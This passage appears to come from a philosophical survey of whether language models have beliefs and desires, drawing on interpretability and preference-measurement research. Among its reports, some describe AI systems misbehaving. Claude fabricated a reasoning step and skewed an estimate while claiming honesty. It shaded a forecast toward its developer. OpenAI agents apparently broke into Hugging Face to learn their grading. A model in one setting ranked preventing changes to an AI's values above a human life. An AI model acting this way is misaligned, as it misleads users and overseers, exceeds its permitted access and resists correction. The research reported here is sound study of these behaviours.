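When an edit does not spread to related facts, this mainly shows a fault in the editing method. The models in Cohen and colleagues' experiment could draw many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, and those in Slocum and colleagues' experiment drew them after training on documents. Holmov and colleagues' hidden facts explain why ROME-style edits do worse. A failure to spread also does not support Ramsey, Stich and Garon's claim that facts in such networks cannot be separated. A fact that changes while everything related to it stays the same is, if anything, too separate to be an ordinary belief.

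Damage to unrelated facts is the failure that could support eliminativism. If every way of changing Curie's field also changed his nationality, those two beliefs would not be functionally discrete. But the damage would have to be unavoidable, and it was avoidable in the butler network with overlapping inputs. The five methods that Huang and colleagues tested are all relatives of ROME, so their results may reflect a shared weakness. A better test would use varied documents to implant a claim about Curie and then check a long list of other facts about him. Even then, some change would be compatible with separate beliefs, because Ramsey and colleagues allowed that gaining one belief often means gaining others.

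A model that only repeats a sentence has not changed its beliefs, so it is not evidence for either side about whether one belief can change without others. After document training on the inverse cube law, the model used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. A student who had memorised an absurd formula for an examination might do the same. This resistance may even be what we should expect from a system with a well-connected picture of physics. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to a false claim predicted well how successfully training would instil it.

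Editing tests whether a system can gain or lose one belief at a time, but functional discreteness also requires that it can use one belief to reach a conclusion without using another that it also holds. If the model has a second reason for the same conclusion, as Clouseau had, removing a fact cannot show whether it used only one of them. To find out, researchers have to trace what happens inside the model as it reaches the answer.

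## 2023 to 2026: whether sparse features restore separate units

To trace how a model reaches an answer, researchers must divide its activations into meaningful parts. Single units are poor candidates because one unit often responds to several unrelated subjects. Ramsey, Stich and Garon limited their 1990 argument to networks of this kind, whose hidden units stand for nothing recognisable. Since 2023 researchers have looked instead for *features*, which are directions in activation space that each respond to one recognisable property.

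### More features than dimensions

A layer can represent more features than it has units, an arrangement called *superposition*. For example, a layer with two units can hold three features if their directions are spread evenly round a circle:

rain: (1, 0)

trains: (−0.5, 0.87)

dogs: (−0.5, −0.87)

The test for a feature multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction, adds the products, and counts a negative total as zero. For a text about rain alone, the activations are (1, 0), and the test gives 1 for rain and 0 for the other two. For a text about rain and trains, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), so the test gives about 0.5 for each and 0 for dogs. If a text is about all three, the directions cancel and the layer loses the information. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

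Neither unit stands for trains, since both also change when the text is about dogs. The layer does have a separate representation of trains, but someone who inspected the units one at a time would miss it. A layer with thousands of units has room for a vast number of directions that barely overlap.

### Learning a dictionary

Researchers do not know a model's features in advance, so they train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to find them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues describe its standard form in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). An encoder turns the model's activation vector **x** into a much longer list **f**, in which most entries are zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

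**f** = ReLU(**Ex** + **b**)

**x**′ = **Df** + **c**

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of **D** is the direction of one feature, and the full set of directions is called a dictionary. Training adjusts **E**, **D**, **b** and **c** to reduce this quantity over many activation vectors:

loss = |**x** − **x**′|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could spread every input over thousands of features that mean nothing individually. Researchers also fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the entries of **f**. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

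*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic showed that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in a language model. In 2024 their colleagues applied the method to the company's Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the leading models. According to Chalmers, their largest dictionary had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. One feature responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified that feature, Claude kept mentioning the bridge.

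These results showed that a large model's activations contain many directions that are both meaningful and causally active. But coverage was incomplete, and only a little over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own feature. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable when Claude itself interpreted them. Other bridges could also activate the Golden Gate feature.

### From Dallas to Austin

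Knowing which features are active does not show which of them led to an answer. Anthropic researchers addressed that problem in March 2025 with *attribution graphs*, which trace how one feature influences another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build them.

They first train a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's feedforward layers from a small number of active features. Putting these features in place of the feedforward layers gives a substitute model. For one particular prompt, they then hold the attention patterns fixed and add error terms that make up for whatever the substitute gets wrong. After that, the input to each feature is a simple sum, apart from the contributions of the prompt's tokens and the error terms:

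input to feature *t* = sum over earlier features *s* of (activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*)

Each term in the sum is an arrow in the graph. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the parts that matter least to the answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" a more likely output. The graph also contained a shortcut that did not depend on working out the state.

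They then tested this account on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. Claude then named the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

This is the closest anyone has come to settling a case like Inspector Clouseau's by looking inside the system. Suppose that the feature for saying "Austin" received an input of 6 by way of Texas and 2 from the shortcut. Three quarters of the input would then have come through Texas. This calculation does not depend on what the model would have done without Texas, so it still works when there is a spare reason, whereas Clark's test fails.

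But the calculation describes the substitute model, which may reach the same answer as Claude differently. The evidence about Claude itself comes from the interventions, which pushed features well outside their normal range, to negative multiples of their original values. The answer "Sacramento" therefore shows that the Texas step can control the output, but not how much that step normally contributes to the answer "Austin".

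The method also has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the substitute without error terms predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. The graphs also don't explain why attention moves information from one token to another, which could be the crucial step for Clouseau. If a model read the butler's story and attended to the sentence about the train instead of the one about the hotel, the graph would show the effect of that sentence but not why the model attended to it.

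Even so, researchers can sometimes use a graph to distinguish the reason a model gives from the process that produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues once found that Claude had started from the answer it was supposed to reach and made up an intermediate value to fit, while presenting this as ordinary reasoning. The shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings also gave reasons that had not determined their choices, but nobody could trace the process that produced those choices.

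### Dictionaries that disagree

If features are the real parts of a model's thinking, different dictionaries trained on the same model should contain the same features. Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries are complete and whether their features are *atomic*, meaning they do not break down further.

To test whether the smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 Small were complete, the researchers added features to them from larger ones. If adding a feature improved the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a dictionary of 768 features.

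To test whether features can be divided into smaller parts, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, fame, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. On average, though, the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions, so a feature can have meaningful parts and still contain something they leave out.

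The penalty encourages compound features. Suppose a model represents blue as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1), so that a blue square is (1, 1). A dictionary with separate features for blue and square uses both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a single "blue square" feature, pointing along the diagonal, uses it at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, so training favours the compound if the dictionary has room for it. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a large one might have nine, one for each combination, even though the model works in the same way.

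A broad feature can also *split* into narrower ones as a dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that became three features in a larger dictionary. In *absorption*, a general feature does not activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For instance, a feature for words beginning with L may not activate on "lion" because a feature for "lion" already represents the first letter. A feature's absence from a log of active features is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

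Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of a feature in the other dictionary. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42 per cent. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so they were not simply noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

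Sparse autoencoders need much more training data to find consistent features than to reconstruct activations well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With one common type of autoencoder on the model Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matched features rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. But the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens already preserved most of the model's predictions. A set of features can therefore summarise activations accurately without being the only set that does.

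Ghosh and colleagues also describe a June 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues that makes the disagreement look less serious. The features that varied with the seed carried little information about the model's predictions, and they fell within small regions of activation space that were stable across seeds. Two dictionaries may thus cover the same plane and differ only in the axes they use to describe it.

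### Features that persist

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that there is a unique set of features after all. They begin with a mathematical result. It assumes that every activation vector is a sum of at most *K* features from a fixed list, or dictionary, that the features occur in enough different combinations, and that their directions are distinct enough to recover. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than *K* features at a time, and a shorter dictionary must use at least 2*K* features for some vectors.

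Their example is a person who looks out every day at a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word, "sidewalktree", would save effort until the person had to describe a tree in a field, which would take a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel half of the first. Separate words for trees and sidewalks work better once both kinds of scene come up.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every feature, so Peng and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. If so, many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. They tested this on two embedding models, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had close matches in all the larger ones.

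The theory also predicts, more surprisingly, that a broad feature lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues found this with a feature for words beginning with "a", which became harder to find as the dictionary grew and then easier again. This pattern disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more features at a time, so some of the reported splitting may result from setting the limit on simultaneous features too low.

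These results are good evidence that dictionaries share a stable core. They fit reasonably well with Paulo and Belrose's finding that the most often active features tended to appear in all nine of their dictionaries for Pythia. But Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, which do not generate answers, and their theory guarantees stability only for common features. Many of the beliefs that folk psychology attributes to people are about rare subjects, such as where Henry left his keys. Features for these would come late in the list, where dictionaries differ most.

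### Whether beliefs need one correct decomposition

A system can be functionally discrete even if there is more than one way to divide it into parts. Similarly, a pilot can describe a wind as a northerly component plus an easterly one, or as a single wind from the north-east, and the plane drifts the same way whichever description the pilot uses.

The choice matters more when someone asks which part caused a result. Suppose a model is reading the butler's story, and (1, 0) represents the closed hotel and (0, 1) the cancelled train. Suppose also that the model's confidence that he is lying is the sum of the two entries. Given both clues, the activations are (1, 1), which sum to 2. A dictionary with separate features assigns 1 to the hotel and 1 to the train, but one with a single feature for "hotel closed and train cancelled" assigns the whole 2 to that feature, so it doesn't show which clue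 the model used.

Other cases can favour one description over the other. If the model reads only about the hotel, the activations are (1, 0) and the total is 1. The separate features already cover this case, but the second dictionary needs another feature. One way of dividing the butler network's weights was better than the alternatives for the same reason. Peng and colleagues' proof also depends on features occurring in varied combinations. Disagreement between dictionaries therefore does not rule out a fact about which clue a model used, because some dictionaries describe its behaviour across cases better than others do.

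Researchers could test this by training several dictionaries with different seeds and building an attribution graph for the Dallas prompt from each. If every graph went through a Texas feature, disagreements between the dictionaries about other features would hardly matter. If some graphs went through Texas and others through a compound of Dallas and Austin, and tests on further prompts supported neither over the other, there would be little reason to say that the model had relied on a belief about Texas.

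The features that best describe a model may also fail to match human concepts. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat human concepts and features as sets of inputs and compare them. In their example, three features cover every picture of a tiger, but one of them also covers every picture of a car. In a standard sparse autoencoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Several features together can enclose a region that no single boundary could, so a human concept may correspond to a combination of features even if none matches it alone.

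Zhang and colleagues argue that a feature seems to have several meanings only when described in human vocabulary, and that it may be detecting one pattern that people have no word for. Churchland would have welcomed such features, since he expected a mature science to describe the mind in unfamiliar categories. But a state can be a belief even if its content is hard to translate. For example, someone can have beliefs about a kind of snow that English has no word for.

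### From concepts to propositions

A more basic problem for vindicating belief is that most features stand for concepts, such as Texas or the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas what people believe are whole propositions. Chalmers allows that a few features may come closer to propositions, such as one in Claude 3 Sonnet for some code's being unsafe, but he thinks there can't be a feature for every proposition. Even 1,000 people and 200 countries give 200,000 propositions of the form "*x* lives in *y*", so 170 such relations would fill a dictionary of 34 million features.

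A model therefore needs to combine concepts, which cognitive scientists call *binding*. As with "cats chase dogs", a list of active features might not show whether Greg lives in Italy and Anna in Peru or the other way round. Chalmers describes a method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues that recovers such pairings in simple texts. One probe finds the names and another finds the countries. A third probe checks which name goes with which country, using a part of activation space where the vectors for bound items have matching values. The output is a proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

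The August 2026 paper by McCoy and colleagues gives the broadest evidence that language models bind concepts systematically. They fitted their role-binding equation to examples that left out certain pairs of word and role, such as a particular word in a particular position, and then tested it on those pairs. They did this to check that the equation wasn't working merely by giving every pair its own unrelated vector. For nearly all the networks they studied, the equation did much better on the omitted pairs than it could have if words and roles did not combine in a regular way.

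The researchers could also reliably edit single elements inside GPT-OSS, the OpenAI model they studied at length. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −14. After they replaced the 3 with an 8 in its activations, it should answer −34, as if the problem were −2 + 8 × −4. Edits of this type worked 98 per cent of the time, and the average over 31 types of edit was 90 per cent. One element can thus change while the others stay the same, even though each is spread over all the units and an edit changes every number in the vectors it affects.

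McCoy and colleagues think networks come close to symbolic structure without implementing it exactly. They trained a separate network to rebuild complex sentences from the vector at the final full stop. It rebuilt 71 per cent correctly from GPT-OSS's own vectors and 96 per cent from the equation's versions of them, although it had never seen those versions in training. This is probably because the model's vectors contain the structure in a noisy form and the equation removes the noise.

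They present this as a middle position between Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that successful networks must implement symbols and a view they call eliminativism, which concerns symbols rather than beliefs. The approximate structure they found is no threat to belief, because people also garble long sentences and the laws of folk psychology hold only roughly. The greater limitation is that the researchers had to propose the roles themselves and tested only a few kinds of task. Nobody has yet shown that the same approach can recover whatever a model is representing in an ordinary conversation.

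Binding also does not distinguish believing a proposition from supposing it or wanting it to be true. But if a binding probe showed that a model represented that Greg lives in Italy, and a truth probe showed that the model treated this as true, together they would come close to identifying an occurrent judgment. Chalmers notes that published work on sparse autoencoders does not clearly show that features encode attitudes such as goals.

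### Whether this is the hidden code

Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded that a hidden code would undermine their argument, and researchers have now found much of that code in networks' activations. Its elements are invisible in single units but have recognisable meanings, and a researcher who knows the code can change one element without changing the others. Researchers can therefore no longer infer from the scrambled look of a network's units that it has no separate, meaningful states.

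But the argument was about memory, and these states are brief. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active only at the line break, though they influenced the whole second line. The Texas features are presumably also active only when the subject comes up.

If the model has a standing belief that Austin is the capital of Texas, it would have to be in the weights that lead from the features for Texas and capitals to the one for saying "Austin". Those weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, and each weight between two features in the substitute model is a separate number, so they are the best candidates so far for separate stored beliefs. Ameisen and colleagues tried to interpret such weights without reference to a particular prompt. The weights were often harder to interpret than the graphs, because features that rarely occur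 together can still have large but meaningless weights between them. The researchers did use the weights to work out how a model adds small numbers. If others could do the same for facts such as the capital of Texas, and confirm the results in the original model, they would have found the kind of code that the 1990 argument assumed was not there.

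## 2022 to 2026: whether trained agents have desires or utility functions

Truth probes and knowledge editing test for beliefs, but a belief that it is raining leads nobody to fetch an umbrella without a desire to stay dry. Evidence about desires has to come from elsewhere, and it is easy to confuse three things when looking for it:

- *Reward* is a number that a training program calculates to score what an agent did.
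- An *internal goal* is a state of the network that represents some outcome and steers the agent towards it.
- A *fitted utility function* is a set of numbers that researchers work out from the agent's choices.

Suppose developers reward a robot for staying dry, and all the dry places in its training are dark. Its network might come to represent only where the nearest dark place is. If researchers then had it choose between pairs of places, the utility function they fitted to its choices might give high values to cellars, even flooded ones.

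### Why reward need not become the goal

In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that developers cannot assume that an agent wants its reward. His reason lies in how *reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent by scoring its actions, uses the number. In a simple version, the program changes the weights after each action by this rule:

change in weights = step size × reward × direction that makes that action more probable

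The reward determines how much training changes the network. The network does not have to receive this number or represent it. If a robot reached shelter because it was heading for a dark patch, a high reward makes it more likely to head for dark patches in future. Training strengthens whatever processes led to the rewarded action, and these may have nothing to do with reward.

This shows that an agent need not want reward, but it doesn't show that an agent can't want it. Language models have learned from a lot of text about how developers grade models. Working out what a grader will accept often earns a higher score, so training could strengthen that habit. If OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how they would be graded, as Jacob Coxon believes, they may be an example. Either way, knowing what developers rewarded is not enough to establish what an agent wants.

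### Cheese or corner

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They trained networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often navigated skilfully to the corner instead. Both "get the cheese" and "go to the corner" would have earned full reward in training.

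Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues looked inside one of these networks in 2023. Its mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. They found eleven channels that tracked where the cheese was. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. By raising a single activation in one of these grids, they could often redirect the mouse, although this worked better for some destinations than others.

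This is good evidence that the network used an internal representation of its target. But the channels look more like a belief about where the cheese is than a desire for it. They affect the mouse's route only because the rest of the network sends the mouse towards the place they mark, and the experiment did not isolate the mechanism that does this. A network that used the same channels to approach cheese when hungry and avoid it when full would be better evidence of a separate desire, because the desire would change while the belief stayed the same.

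### Turning choices into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, started from choices instead. They repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two described outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the earth. The researchers presented each pair in both orders to cancel any tendency to favour the option listed first.

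They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the formula predicts that the model will choose x with probability Φ(1/√2), or about 0.76.

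The fit improved as models became larger. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent.

Consistency of this kind is weaker evidence of desire than it seems. Any finite ranking has a utility function if it is complete, meaning that it covers every pair, and transitive, meaning that it contains no cycles. One can simply define:

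U(x) = number of outcomes ranked below x

A ranking of finitely many options can be turned into a utility function by giving each option the number of options ranked below it. If x ranks above y, x gets the higher number, because y and everything below y are also below x. A program that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet has a utility function in this sense, but nobody would say that it wants that option.

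Predicting unseen choices is a harder test. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the formula has to account for all of them with only two numbers per outcome. It did this well for large models, which makes their preferences a real pattern in Dennett's sense. But the alphabetical program would pass this test too. Desires are supposed to explain what a system does, so the fitted utilities should also predict behaviour other than answering A or B.

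Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also used utilities to calculate exchange rates, and found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives. How seriously to take this figure depends on how consistent the underlying preferences are in other settings.

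### Better versions of the same outcome

Someone who would choose a medicine that eases a disease over a free holiday should also choose a medicine that cures it. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this idea to test whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives, 20 times each. A model should choose a better version over the alternatives at least as often as it chooses a worse one.

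Across 16 model configurations, this held all the way up the ladder in an average of only 59.5 per cent of comparisons. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time. They did not apply that ranking consistently when comparing the versions with other outcomes. Larger models were not always more coherent. Reasoning before answering helped more than size did, raising the scores of three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points.

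The test is very strict in that a single changed answer out of 20 can cause a dip that counts as failure, but lenient in that a model that never chose any version on the ladder would pass. Ajayi and colleagues did find that a version's position on its ladder helped predict choices left out of the fit. So the models have preferences that respond to how good an outcome is, but these are less orderly than a utility function implies.

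### The same question in a different setting

Mazeika and colleagues had found that fitted utilities stayed much the same when they translated or reworded the questions. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead varied the task in which the question appeared. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without any writing task.

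The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. However, 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

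A model writing a Reddit post might choose what suits the post rather than what it prefers. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate these two explanations. But the same doubt applies to questions asked without a setting, because a model may answer them as it expects a helpful assistant to answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises the related problem that the classical theory of revealed preference assumes a single agent makes all the choices.

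### From choosing to acting

If a model wants an outcome, it should be willing to work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted utilities that predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

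| Comparison | How often judges preferred the work done under the first condition |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

Offering a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the models' work, although they could do better, since a plain appeal for effort improved it. The entries got worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the outcome sometimes did matter. This counts against explaining the models' indifference as conscientiousness, like that of a translator who works equally hard for every client. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that training had probably taught models to avoid, and this aversion affected the work, but the fitted ranking did not.

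Other experiments did find preferences affecting behaviour. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes. They told the models that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models tended to give estimates that helped the good cause. In one case, the estimate had to be below 40 million to help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised this in steps to 36 million while repeating that it was giving an honest estimate.

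When Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user, several tended to pick the one they had said they preferred. In an exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. So preferences can influence action, but researchers cannot yet say when they will. Preferences may have more influence on tasks that leave the answer open, such as making an estimate or a random choice, than on tasks that have their own standard of quality.

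In the most recent study, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts looked for preferences in how models played three games where what is best for one player can harm the group or the environment. They estimated how much each model valued its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment, while allowing for short-sighted planning and random errors. Preferences measured by standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game had some predictive value in the others.

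Preferences that carry over from game to game are better evidence of desire than consistent answers to questions, because the same preferences help to explain different actions. However, Abels and colleagues had given the models 24 different descriptions of what to care about, so some of these preferences may come from the instructions rather than from the models.

### A direction for preference

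Researchers have also found something like a truth direction for preferences inside models. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to read utilities from activations, and the probes worked better in larger models. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested whether such a direction controls choices. They had two models choose between pairs of tasks, such as writing a story or solving a mathematics problem, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities fitted to these choices. On new tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B.

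In Gemma, they added this direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The model chose the first task between 1 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the change. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The probe also tracked changes in preference: it normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but this reversed when the model played an evil character. The scores from a probe trained on a separate model that only encoded the text did not reverse, so the direction seems to reflect more than a task's subject.

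This evidence for a desire-like state is about as direct as the evidence that truth directions give for judgments. But the same probe also scored true statements above false ones. That makes sense for an assistant trained to say true things, but the direction may therefore mark whatever is good to produce. It must be possible to believe something without desiring it, as the woman with the umbrella believes it will rain and wishes it would not. Researchers could test this with unwelcome truths, such as accurate reports of disasters, which a truth probe should score high and a desire probe should score low.

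The experiment also tests which tasks a model prefers, such as mathematics over fiction, whereas desire as a propositional attitude usually means wanting the world to be a certain way.

### Desires in a text file

Language agents appear to avoid these difficulties, because their goals are written down. In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent stores its observations and goals as English sentences in a memory file. A language model reads the relevant sentences and writes a plan for the day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

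Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this counts as a desire on almost every major theory of desire. The agent behaves in ways that would tend to bring the party about if its beliefs were true, and an observer could hardly explain what it does that day without mentioning the party. It also satisfies Fodor's stricter theory, because the sentence has a meaning and helps cause the behaviour. The main exception is the view that desiring something involves being disposed to feel pleasure at it, since an agent without conscious experience could not feel pleasure.

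These goals even have the functional discreteness that Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not find in Network A, because anyone can delete the sentence about the party without changing the others. But that sentence is in a file outside the network and has an effect only because the language model responds to it, which raises the original question again. If an agent has two recorded reasons to visit the café, the file does not show which one the model acted on, just as a list of Alice's desires would not show why she went to her office.

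### Stable goals or many small drives

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious about language models in general. They argue that the models have real internal representations, but that it is still unclear whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think instability may be the most serious problem for attributing beliefs and desires to models, because small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour.

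They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. This fits the evidence on changing settings, but it implies that a preference measured in one conversation is weak evidence about preferences in the next. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the varied behaviour. The giraffe estimates could fit this, since a user might like to see money go to a good cause. But a goal of pleasing the user does not so easily explain why Claude gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when a user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering OpenAI, since an investor wants an accurate forecast in both cases.

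The eliminativist alternative is that a model has no desires, only many drives that particular contexts set off. Goldstein and Levinstein raise a similar possibility, that an agent's apparent goals might be a "patchwork of competing dispositional sources" left by different stages of training and by instructions. In 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope proposed that reinforcement produces "shards", pieces of decision-making that become active in situations like those in which they earned reward. The mouse that sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the corner fits this description well.

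A drive that depends on context can still be a desire. Many people want coffee only in the morning. A better way to distinguish a desire from a reflex is to block the usual route and see whether the system finds another. The mouse passes this test to a modest degree, since it reaches the corner through mazes it has never seen. If an agent had a patchwork of such drives, it would have many small desires. That would undermine broad claims, such as that GPT-4o values some nationalities above others, but not the claim that the mouse was trying to reach the corner.

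### Whether people would pass the same tests

Human preferences also shift with wording. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble. When the same outcome was described as 400 people dying, only 22 per cent preferred it. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses a version of this problem to test language models.

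Some of the shifts run in the same direction as in people. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models were on average more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use, and similar cues affect human shoppers. People also violate the consistency that utility theory requires. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a safe bet over a risky one and then put a higher price on the risky one.

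If these failures showed that models have no desires, they would show the same about people. Most philosophers would instead conclude that desires need not fit a utility function. Turner and Pope proposed shards as an account of human values, so an eliminativist who accepts them for machines could apply them to people too.

People perform better when they want the outcome of their work. In a 2016 study by Jeffrey Carpenter and Erick Gong, people did clerical work for a randomly assigned US presidential campaign, and they did more of it when they preferred that campaign's candidate. Zhou and Ackerman found no such effect in the models they tested. Some human desires also persist across different activities. A thirsty person will walk, pay or ask for water, whether they are writing a school essay or a Reddit post. A comparable test for a model would check whether one preference, which the model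 was not instructed to have, affects its choices, its estimates and the quality of its work in several settings.

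## 2023 to 2026: what might replace belief and desire

Chemists dropped phlogiston partly because metals gain weight when they burn, which is easy to explain if the metal combines with oxygen but hard to explain if it releases phlogiston. Eliminativists need a similar replacement for belief and desire. Churchland's candidate, regions of activation space, explained concepts fairly well but action badly. Research on machine learning has since produced other candidates.

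A successor to the concepts of belief and desire should predict behaviour better than they do. Researchers should be able to change the state it describes and predict the result. It should also settle cases that they leave open, such as people who only half match the stereotype for a belief. A concept that met all these conditions might still refine the concept of belief, as decision theory does, rather than replace it. It might also presuppose that concept, if nobody could explain the new state without saying what the system believes or wants.

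### A log of thoughts

Chalmers starts from a problem that David Lewis set in 1974. Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody knows every physical fact about a person, but researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network. Chalmers calls the corresponding project *propositional interpretability*. Its aim is to work out a system's propositional attitudes from its computations and the relevant facts about its surroundings.

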